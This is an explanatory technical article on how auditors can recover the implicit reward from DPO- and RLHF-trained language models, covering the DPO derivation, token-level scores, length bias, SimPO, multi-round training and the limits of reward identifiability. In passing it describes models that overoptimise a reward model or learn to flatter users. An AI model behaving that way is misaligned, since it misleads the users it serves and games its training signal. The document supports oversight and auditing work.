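# Recovering the reward from preference-trained language models for auditing

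## Preference training with and without a separate reward model

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. They first train the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, then usually fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote, and only then train it on these comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it is often easier to collect such judgements than to get experts to write good answers.

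Developers use the comparisons in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second network to score answers, then train the language model to score well. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a second network. Both methods push the model towards some answers and away from others. We can describe that push as a reward, a number for each answer that is higher the more training favoured it. RLHF gives the developer a network that computes such a number, but after DPO, anyone who wants it has to work it out from the language model.

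### One prompt, two answers, one label

A preference dataset is a list of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. For example, a user asks how long to boil an egg. One answer gives a time and describes the yolk, while the other gives the same time after three paragraphs of background. A labeller, who may be a paid person or another language model, marks the short answer as better. The dataset records this judgement as a triple: the prompt *x*, the preferred answer *y*<sub>w</sub> ("winning") and the rejected answer *y*<sub>l</sub> ("losing"). In its basic form, the dataset does not include the labeller's reasons or how much better the preferred answer was.

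*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such data for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. This part of the work used about 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a fair share of the labels depended on who was judging, and a reward learned from those labels includes that noise.

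In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat the text so far as the situation and the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action, which adds that token to the text. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the policy's probability for the whole response, π(*y*|*x*). They stress that this setup lacks a reward. Unlike a game, a conversation has no rule for who has won, so developers have to build the reward from data.

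The *reference model*, π<sub>ref</sub>, is the checkpoint where preference training starts, normally the model produced by fine-tuning on example answers. Its weights stay fixed while training updates the policy's weights.

Getting from labels to a reward takes an assumption about how the one produces the other. The usual choice is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which supposes that every answer has a score *r*(*x*, *y*) and that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between their scores:

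$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and a 3-point lead raises it to 95%. Adding 5 to both scores leaves these chances unchanged, so preference labels can't determine where zero lies on the scale.

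Scores cannot always represent people's preferences. For example, if people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores fits. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) lists two approximations on which RLHF rests. The first is replacing pairwise preferences with scores for single answers. The second is assuming that a reward model trained on those scores will stay accurate on the new kinds of answer that the policy comes to produce.

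### RLHF: fit a scorer, then optimise against it

The network that learns the scores is the *explicit reward model*. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a fine-tuned language model by replacing the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They trained it to minimise −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)), averaged over the pairs. This loss is close to zero when the preferred answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected answer's score rises above the preferred answer's. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, while the largest policy it scored had 175 billion. To test how well such models generalise to new people, they split the labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained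 on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, which is not far from the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

The policy's training then has this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, measured by the *KL divergence*. This can be estimated by drawing many answers from the policy, dividing the policy's probability for each answer by the reference model's, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the two models agree completely, and log 2, about 0.69, if the policy gives every answer it produces twice the probability that the reference model gave it. The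 coefficient beta (β) multiplies the penalty, so a larger beta keeps the policy closer to its starting point, even when moving further would increase the reward.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on the sort of answers it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

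Text consists of discrete tokens, so a developer can't differentiate the score through a sampled answer and as standard uses a reinforcement learning algorithm instead. The usual one is PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced for simulated robots and Atari games. In the language-model version, the policy writes a batch of answers, and the reward is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, predicts this reward. PPO makes tokens more probable where the reward beat the prediction and less probable where it fell short. It goes over each batch several times before the policy writes a new one, but it clips the training objective. Once a token's probability has moved in the favoured direction by more than a set fraction (20%, say) from its value when the policy wrote the batch, moving it further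 doesn't improve the objective. The clip discourages large changes within a single round of updates, while the KL penalty discourages total drift from the reference model.

This procedure is resource-intensive. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once. But it can work very well. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. The developer ends up with two models, the policy that users will talk to and the reward model used to train it.

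### DPO: one classification loss

DPO starts from the same triples, the same Bradley-Terry assumption and the same objective. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that the best policy for that objective has a fixed mathematical relation to the reward, so the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward score. Training then becomes a problem of classifying which of two answers the labeller preferred.

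For both the short and the long answer to the egg question, the developer divides the probability the policy gives the answer by the probability the reference model gives it. The logarithm of this ratio, times beta, is the answer's *implicit reward*. The loss has the same form as the reward model's loss above, with implicit rewards in place of the network's scores. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

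If beta is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the short answer and halved that of the long one, the implicit rewards are about +0.07 and −0.07. This gap of 0.14 corresponds to a 53% chance that the labeller prefers the short answer. A 73% chance needs a gap of 1, which requires the odds between the two answers to shift by a factor of about 22,000. Spread over the 200 tokens of a single answer, that shift is roughly 5% per token.

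Standard DPO training doesn't require sampling new answers from the policy or using a value function. According to Xiao and colleagues, it requires two models in memory, the policy and the reference. It produces a trained policy but no separate reward model.

DPO is one of the *direct alignment algorithms*, which also include IPO, SLiC and SimPO. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* proposed IPO, which trains the gap between the two log ratios towards a fixed target. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) adapted SLiC to human preferences in *SLiC-HF*, using a loss that stops increasing the preferred answer's lead once it reaches a set margin. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log probability per token. Anyone recovering a reward afterwards has to know which of these losses the developer used,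 because the log ratio to the reference model is the score that DPO trains on but is the wrong formula for a SimPO model.

A policy trained without a reward model in the training loop can still learn preferences that came from one, because a reward model may have labeled the training data. Zhao and colleagues tried one variant of SLiC that trains directly on human comparisons, and another that first trains a ranking or reward model and uses it to sort the language model's own answers into winners and losers. In part of their work, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, scored them with an existing ranking model, PairRM, and used the top and bottom answers as the preferred and rejected pair.

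### Why an auditor might want the reward

An auditor here is someone who checks a trained model, whether for a regulator, a customer or another team in the same company. Testing the model shows how it responds to the prompts the auditor tried, while a reward would show what training encouraged and give a score to any answer, including those the model seldom gives. Auditors are mostly interested in effects that nobody intended. If labellers tend to prefer longer or more flattering answers, for example, training can favour length and flattery along with quality. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, had a DPO-trained model write several answers to each prompt and ranked them by implicit reward. The top-ranked answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the bottom-ranked ones. Preferred and rejected answers differed little in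 length in UltraFeedback, the preference dataset behind the model, so checking average lengths in the data would not have revealed this pattern. Subtracting 0.023 from the reward for every character reduced the average difference to −21 characters. The raw difference doesn't show whether the reward favoured length itself or content that needs more space, and some of the extra length may have been worth having. Zhao and colleagues' summaries grew from about 24 words to about 38 with preference training, and human raters still preferred them when the comparison held length fixed.

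### Three kinds of access

What an auditor can compute depends on what the developer hands over.

- **Weights of both the policy and the reference model.** The auditor can run both networks on any answer, including one that the auditor has written, and calculate the implicit reward directly, given beta. Chen and colleagues worked from a pair of checkpoints in this way. The auditor can also examine the networks' internal activations. Having the policy alone isn't enough for the DPO formula. Rafailov and colleagues met a version of this problem in training: where they lacked the original starting model, they made a substitute by fine-tuning on the preferred answers. An auditor could try the same, at the cost of a reward measured from a different starting point.

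- **Token probabilities only.** The auditor sends text through an interface and gets back the probability of each token, without seeing any weights. If the interface covers both models and accepts answers that the auditor supplies, adding up the logarithms gives the same implicit reward as the weights would. An interface to the policy alone supplies half of the ratio. One that reports only the few most probable tokens at each position leaves a gap wherever an answer contains an unlikely word.

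- **Sampled text only.** This is the position of an ordinary user. Counting how often each answer turns up won't recover its probability, because long answers almost never repeat: an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, comes up about once in 10<sup>30</sup> tries. The auditor has to infer the reward from patterns across many different answers, which is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that one assumes to be pursuing it.

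## Theory: the reward implied by a model's probabilities

Each reward has one policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective. We can calculate the reward from that policy and the reference model, up to a constant for each prompt.

### From a reward to its best policy and back

Take a single prompt *x*. Both terms of the RLHF objective are averages over the policy's own responses, so for this prompt they combine into one:

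$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

To find the policy that maximises this, Rafailov and colleagues divide by −β, which turns it into a quantity to minimise, and move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

The bottom of this fraction would be a probability distribution over responses, except that its values don't generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, the normaliser *Z*(*x*), fixes that:

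$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π\*) − log *Z*(*x*). *Z*(*x*) depends only on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and β, so the best policy is the one that minimises the divergence. The divergence is zero when π and π\* are the same distribution and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π\*, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one response's reward is higher than another's by β, the odds of the first over the second are about 2.7 times what they were under the reference model.

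Rafailov and colleagues credit this result to earlier work, and they note that it is hard to use directly because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> responses of 100 tokens. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

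The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which of two responses scores higher. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy plus an amount that depends only on the prompt.

### A prompt with three possible answers

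Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and beta is 1. The second and third columns below are given, and the rest is calculated from them.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Best policy | Log ratio to the reference | Log ratio to a uniform distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.450 | 0.856 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.550 | −0.655 |
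| Third | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.550 | −2.061 |

The fourth column sums to *Z* = 1.733, so log *Z* is 0.550. Each log ratio to the reference is the reward minus 0.550, so both gaps of 1 between neighbouring answers are unchanged.

The last column shows what an auditor would get by wrongly assuming that the reference model gave each answer a probability of one third. The gaps become 1.51 and 1.41. A wrong reference adds an error to each answer's reward, equal to beta times the log of the answer's true reference probability divided by the assumed one. Here, the auditor attributes to preference training a tendency to favor the first answer that the model already had before that training. This error can reverse a ranking. If the second answer's reward had been 1.3, it would have led the first by 0.3, but the uniform reference would put it 0.21 behind.

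A wrong beta is a less serious error, because it multiplies every reward gap by the same factor and doesn't change the order of the answers. If the developer had trained with a beta of 0.5, the policy's probabilities would have moved further, to about 0.919, 0.075 and 0.007. The log ratios would be 2 apart, and multiplying by 0.5 would give the correct gaps of 1. An auditor who assumed a beta of 1 would report gaps of 2 and predict that a labeller prefers the first answer to the second 88% of the time, when the right figure is 73%. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for their summarisation task, so a guess could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

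The sign of an implicit reward means little. The second answer's reward is 0, but its log ratio is −0.55. If the two models differ at all, the average log ratio is always negative over responses that the reference model writes (−0.25 in this example) and always positive over responses that the policy writes (0.19 here). *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses the negative average to explain why the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers often both fall during DPO training, while the gap between them widens. Developers commonly make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so those answers resemble what the reference model writes, and their average log ratio has to drop below zero as the policy moves away from it. When the researchers skipped this fine-tuning, the preferred answers' implicit rewards stayed above zero.

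### The DPO loss

DPO puts the expression for the reward into the Bradley-Terry model. The model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log *Z*(*x*) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can supply, and the loss takes the same form as a reward model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

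The same cancellation works for full rankings of several answers. In the three-answer example, a labeller with the stated rewards would prefer the first answer to the second 73% of the time. With unlimited labels of this kind, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of neighbouring answers are 1 apart, as they are under the policy in the table. DPO would therefore reach the same policy as RLHF with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser.

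The implicit reward is, by construction, the score that the DPO loss fits at every step of training, whether or not training has converged. With real data, an auditor needs evidence that this score matches what the labellers wanted. The size of a reward gap is especially doubtful as a guide to their preferences. If the labels never contradict each other, the loss keeps falling as the gaps widen, so part of a gap's size reflects how long the developer kept training.

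Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive the same log ratio without starting from the RLHF objective. They treat a policy update as a gain in information and show that the ratio of new to old probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, is a distribution describing what the update added. If an update made safe sentences more probable, for example, this would be a distribution over safe sentences. They then assume that the preferred answers come from the reference model and the rejected ones from some worse policy. If the ratio of the reference's probabilities to the worse policy's is proportional to a power of the ratio of the target's to the reference's, then the log ratio plus a constant is the only form of reward with which preference training recovers the target.

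They tested this on small artificial policies that choose from a fixed list of options. DPO's log ratio came closer to the target than SLiC, SimPO and two other losses. They had built the data to satisfy the condition, so the result confirms the algebra but can't show how often ordinary preference data satisfies that condition. They also looked at real instruction-following datasets and concluded that the labels fit a description of the step to the target better than a description of the target itself. This supports measuring a model against its reference.

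### How to read the reward from two models

An auditor with access to both models can compute the implicit reward as follows.

1. Find out which checkpoint served as the reference model and what beta was.
2. Convert the prompt and the response into tokens, using the tokeniser and chat template from training. The template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. With the wrong template, both models receive an input unlike those in training, and the ratio between them may reflect the template more than the answer.
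3. Run each model once over the whole text. The response is fixed, so nothing needs sampling. At each position, record the log of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, before any sampling settings such as temperature change it.
4. Add up these logs for the response only. Leave out the prompt, and include the token that ends the answer if the training loss counted it.
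5. Subtract the reference model's total from the policy's total and multiply by beta.

The code published by Rafailov and colleagues performs the last step in one line. For the two answers about boiling an egg, suppose the short one has a total log-probability of −41 under the policy and −44 under the reference model, and the long one has −118 and −117. With a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.1. The gap of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% chance that a labeller prefers the short answer. Neither reward means much alone, and the constant that cancels between two answers to the same prompt does not cancel between answers to different prompts. Precision also matters because the differences are small relative to the totals. A 1% error in either of the long answer's totals would be larger than the difference between them.

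### Rewards for single tokens

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and so is the implicit reward. This makes it possible to give every token a score and see where in an answer the reward comes from. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by treating a whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derived it again with each token as an action, chosen after the text so far, *s*. Their derivation uses a value *V*(*s*), the most that a policy could still expect to gain from that point on, counting reward minus the KL penalty. For the best policy, choosing token *a* and so arriving at the longer text *s*′ gives:

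$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$$

A token's score is therefore any reward for the token itself plus the change in value it produces. Summing the scores along a response cancels the intermediate values, so the only value left is the one at the prompt, which plays the role that β log *Z*(*x*) played before.

The three-answer example shows how much of a token's score can come from what is likely to follow it. Suppose the first and second answers share an opening token and then differ, the third opens with another token, and the reward is given only at the end. The shared opening token has a probability of 0.8 under the reference model and 0.958 under the policy, so it scores 0.18. The next token scores 0.27 in the first answer and −0.73 in the second, so the totals are 0.45 and −0.55 as before. No labeller or reward model ever scored the opening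 token, but its score is positive because it rules out the worst answer. Similarly, a harmless word can score badly because it tends to lead to a bad answer.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues examined such scores in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, after DPO training on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had named a salary range of 38k to 45k and received an offer of 38k. The researchers copied a correct summary and changed the offer to "250k" and the entry-level job to a "management position". When they coloured each token by its score, the false tokens stood out, the other tokens kept similar scores, and the second error was still visible after the first. They got the same result when they added a "busted knee" to the summary of a post about running and an "iPhone" to one about cameras. In all three cases, the correct summary had the higher total score.

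This is encouraging, since the training labels applied only to whole summaries. But the evidence is a handful of examples with errors chosen by the researchers, who call it qualitative and ask for a larger study. The low score of "250k" could also have another explanation. A salary of 250k is improbable after that post, so training that merely made the policy more confident in already probable tokens would lower its score too. Colouring the same tokens by their probability under the reference model would help to show whether the low score reflects the error or only the token's improbability. An auditor could use token scores to find passages worth examining, but should be cautious about treating them as a judgement on each word.

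### Why longer answers tend to score higher

The effect of length on the implied reward depends on which model wrote the answer. Each token drawn from the policy raises the log ratio on average, for the same reason that whole responses from the policy have a positive average log ratio. If the average increase is 0.02 per token and beta is 0.1, the implied reward averages 0.2 for a 100-token answer and 1.0 for a 500-token answer. That difference alone would imply a 69% chance that a labeller prefers the longer answer. Tokens drawn from the reference model instead lower the log ratio slightly on average.

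This fits a pattern that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports from earlier work. A DPO model's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on preference data like its training data, but substantially on responses sampled from the trained policy. The pattern would also help explain the length bias that Chen and colleagues found, since they ranked answers that the DPO model itself had written. An auditor who tests for length bias only on the training pairs is likely to underestimate it.

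Searching hard for probable answers can expose the same weakness. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers at once. They show that on a DPO policy this amounts to searching for answers with a high reward minus the KL penalty. With GPT-4 as judge, keeping five candidates raised the summaries' win rates by 10–15% over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rates fell.

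Developers can also deal with length in the training loss, and then the formula for the reward changes. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) subtracts a penalty for length, α times the number of tokens, inside the KL-penalised objective. Solving for the reward as before gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha|y|+\text{a constant for the prompt}$$

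The penalty term α|*y*| has a plus sign because the reward that must fit the labels is the labellers' own, including any taste for long answers, while the policy is trained to maximize that reward minus the penalty. For a model trained this way, the plain log ratio is the reward with the length penalty already subtracted, and adding α|*y*| recovers the labellers' reward. Chen and colleagues instead subtracted their length correction from the implicit reward of an ordinary DPO model after training. In both cases beta has to be right, because it sets the weight of the log ratio relative to the length term.

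### SimPO defines a different reward

In symbols, Meng and colleagues define SimPO's reference-free score as

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Dividing by the length |*y*| is essential because every token's log-probability is negative, so a plain sum gives long answers low scores. If the preferred answer is the longer one, training on the plain sum has to inflate the probabilities of long texts to put it ahead. DPO partly offsets this by subtracting the reference model's total, which also falls with length. On held-out data, Meng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between average log-probability per token and response length was 0.82 for a version of SimPO without the averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. A higher correlation didn't necessarily mean that a model wrote longer answers, since DPO's were about as long as SimPO's, or slightly shorter.

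The SimPO score measures how probable an answer is under the trained policy, whereas DPO's implicit reward measures how much training changed that probability. The two can therefore rank the same answers differently. For example, one 100-token answer might have an average log-probability of −0.5 under both the policy and the reference model, while another of the same length has −0.8 under the policy and −0.9 under the reference model. With a beta of 0.1, DPO's implicit rewards are 0 and 1, so the second answer ranks higher. By SimPO's score the first ranks higher, whatever beta is. Such disagreements are common. Meng and colleagues looked at the training pairs for which a DPO model's implicit reward favoured the preferred answer, and in almost half of them the preferred answer had the lower average log-probability. Applying SimPO's formula to a DPO model would therefore reverse the implicit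 reward's ranking on almost half of those pairs.

SimPO's loss also requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin γ, so it uses σ(gap − γ) where DPO uses σ(gap). That expression can't be a true preference probability, because with a margin of 1 and two equal scores it gives each answer a 27% chance of beating the other, and the two chances should sum to 100%. SimPO scores can rank answers, but an auditor shouldn't convert them into preference rates as one might with DPO's.

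### When the formula works after RLHF

The derivation of π\* does not depend on DPO. If a developer trains a policy with PPO against an explicit reward model and reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the log ratio gives the reward model's scores, again up to a constant for each prompt. This would let an auditor check a reward model that the developer supplied, or estimate one that the developer withheld. The auditor would need to know beta and the reference model, and the developer must have optimised this objective without extra terms.

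Reaching the optimum is the hardest condition to meet. The derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to answers, but training a real network changes the probabilities of many answers at once. An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues gives direct evidence that training can miss the optimum. They trained a small model, GPT-2-large, to write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At every level of KL divergence, DPO obtained a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO had access to the classifier. An optimal policy has the highest reward possible for its divergence, so the PPO policies weren't optimal, and their log ratios can't have matched the classifier's scores exactly.

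If training stops short of the optimum, the recovered reward can still rank responses correctly. For example, a run with a beta of 1 that stops when every log-ratio gap is half its final size looks just like a finished run with a beta of 2. But training may learn some parts of the reward earlier than others, and then stopping early distorts the ranking as well as the scale. This can't be detected from the formula, because any policy is the optimum for its own implicit reward. Even the log ratio between two models that never went through preference training gives a well-formed reward, though no one used that reward in training.

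### Several rounds of training

Sometimes there is a single obvious reference model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models to turn questions into database queries. They fine-tuned each model on example solutions, sampled new solutions from it, ran the queries to see which were correct, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones for one round of DPO. The fine-tuned model was the reference, so the implicit reward measured against it covers all the preference training they gave the model.

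Other developers train in rounds. Chen and colleagues repeated DPO on data that the model had generated and ranked, and in each round the reference was the policy from the round before. Call the starting model π₀ and the policies after the first and second rounds π₁ and π₂. The log ratios add up:

$$\log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_0}=\log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}+\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}$$

Measuring π₂ against π₁ gives the implicit reward of the second round, and measuring it against π₀ gives the total for both rounds, provided beta was the same in each. If beta changed, no single multiplier gives the right total, and the auditor also needs π₁. Chen and colleagues ranked new answers using only the latest round, comparing the current policy with the one just before it. An auditor who wants to know what the whole process encouraged would measure against π₀ instead.

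The earlier checkpoints may not be public, or their history may be unclear. Meng and colleagues started some of their experiments from the released Llama 3 and Mistral chat models, whose developers had not disclosed their preference training. They couldn't tell whether these checkpoints had gone through the full RLHF process, and treated them as ordinary fine-tuned models. A log ratio measured against such a checkpoint reflects only the later training. If the chat model already flattered its users, and the later training left the probability of flattering answers unchanged, the log ratio for those answers would be zero, and the auditor would find no reward for flattery even though the final model flatters. Measuring against the original pretrained model would capture the flattery, but it would also capture every other difference between a chat model and a text predictor, such as the tendency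 to answer questions at all.

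## Theory: what a trained model cannot reveal about its reward

An auditor may want to know which reward the policy is optimal for, or which reward was encoded in the labels or reward model used for training (the *training reward*). Any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the log ratio to the reference model always gives the first. It matches the training reward only if training converged and the assumptions behind the formula held.

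Suppose a developer's reward model subtracts 2 points from any answer that contains an invented citation, but training stops early, when the penalty in the log ratio is only 0.5. The smaller penalty describes the policy correctly, but it is a quarter of the one in the training reward. The auditor would need the developer's training records or the reward model to discover the shortfall.

Even after perfect training, more than one reward fits the same policy.

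### Many rewards fit one policy

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats each source of evidence as a function that turns a reward into something an observer could see, such as a policy or a set of comparisons. If two rewards lead to the same observations, no amount of data can separate them. A reward is *identifiable* if no other reward would produce the same observations, and partially identifiable if some others would. This ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the observations gives the same answer to the auditor's question.

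Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy when the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. They proved that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function *v* that assigns a number to each situation, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal and *v* the value function. The value function gives the most that the agent can still expect to gain from each situation.

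Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give a version with a reference policy, which corresponds to the KL penalty in preference training. For text, choosing token *a* after the text *s* always produces the same longer text *s*′. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the rewards that fit are

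$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}+v(s)-v(s')$$

The same equation appeared in the derivation of token scores, where the value function came from a known reward. Here the reward is unknown, so *v* can be anything, as long as it is zero once the answer has ended. Cao and colleagues explain this by counting. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a reward has 50,000 numbers for each partial text, one per possible next token. The policy determines only 49,999 independent numbers, because its probabilities sum to 1, so one number per partial text remains undetermined.

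Changing *v* moves reward between earlier and later tokens. This is *potential shaping*, which assigns a quantity to each state and adds the change in that quantity over each step to the step's reward. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, in this setting, a change to the reward preserves the optimal policy if and only if it is potential shaping.

A two-token response shows how much freedom this gives. Suppose a user asks "Are you sure the ice is safe?" and the only possible answers are "Not safe", "Not sure", "Quite safe" and "Quite sure". The reference model gives every token a probability of one half. The policy opens with "Not" 80% of the time and follows "Not" with "safe" 75% of the time. With a beta of 1 and a value of zero at the prompt, all three rewards below produce this policy.

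| Value assigned to the text after "Not" | Reward for "Not" | Reward for "safe" | Reward for "sure" | Total for "Not safe" | Total for "Not sure" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0.88 | −0.22 |
| 0.47 | 0 | 0.88 | −0.22 | 0.88 | −0.22 |
| 1 | −0.53 | 1.41 | 0.31 | 0.88 | −0.22 |

The reward for "Not" is positive in the first row, zero in the second and negative in the third. In the third row, the policy produces "Not" despite its negative reward because it leads to tokens with higher rewards. The totals are the same in each row, so an auditor can tell that the policy's reward is 1.10 higher for "Not safe" than for "Not sure", but cannot tell whether the reward for the word "Not" is positive.

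The first row contains the plain log ratios, the token scores that Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues coloured in their summaries. These scores correctly record how training changed each token's probability, but treating them as per-token rewards assumes *v* = 0 without evidence. Knowledge from outside the model can justify a choice of *v*. For example, the second row is right if the auditor knows that the developer scored only finished answers.

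Cao and colleagues found two ways to narrow the range of rewards, but neither helps much with text. The reward becomes identifiable up to a constant if an observer sees two agents with the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or sometimes with different discount rates. In text, adding a token always has the same result, so the environment never differs. A single agent can also be enough if its reward stays the same over time and every situation can be reached from the start in the same number of steps. Text doesn't meet the second condition, because a partial answer of 10 tokens can arise only at step 10.

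### Prompts, scale and rare answers

The value at the prompt is also undetermined, because labellers compared only answers to the same prompt. This value is a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt, so implicit rewards can't be compared across prompts. Skalse and colleagues show that if labellers also compared behaviour from different starting points, only a single constant would remain undetermined for the whole dataset. Training an explicit reward model only on differences within each prompt doesn't make its scores comparable across prompts, even though they look comparable.

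If beta is unknown, the scale of the reward cannot be determined. For rewards learned from labels, the scale also depends on how often labellers contradict themselves, because the Bradley-Terry model uses that frequency to measure the gap between two answers. Skalse and colleagues show that perfectly consistent comparisons are less informative than noisy ones, because they reveal only which answers rank higher.

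An auditor who can only sample text also can't measure the implicit reward of answers that the policy almost never gives. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers to some prompt include advice to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The auditor draws 10,000 answers from the policy and finds no such advice. The policy's rate is then probably below 0.03%, which puts the implicit reward of these answers as a group below about −3.5 if beta is 1. The auditor can't tell from the samples alone whether it is −4 or −40. An interface that always returns the most probable text provides even less information than random samples, because it shows which token ranked first at each step but not by how much.

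Conversations add another ambiguity because the user's next message is unpredictable, and a policy depends only on the average reward over the possible replies. Suppose users thank the model half the time and complain half the time. A reward of +2 for thanks and −2 for complaints averages zero, so it produces the same policy as a reward that gives 0 for either reaction. If users thanked the model 90% of the time, the averages would be 1.6 and 0, and the two rewards could produce different policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on such outcomes, a reward inferred under one set of probabilities can be almost unconstrained wherever those probabilities change.

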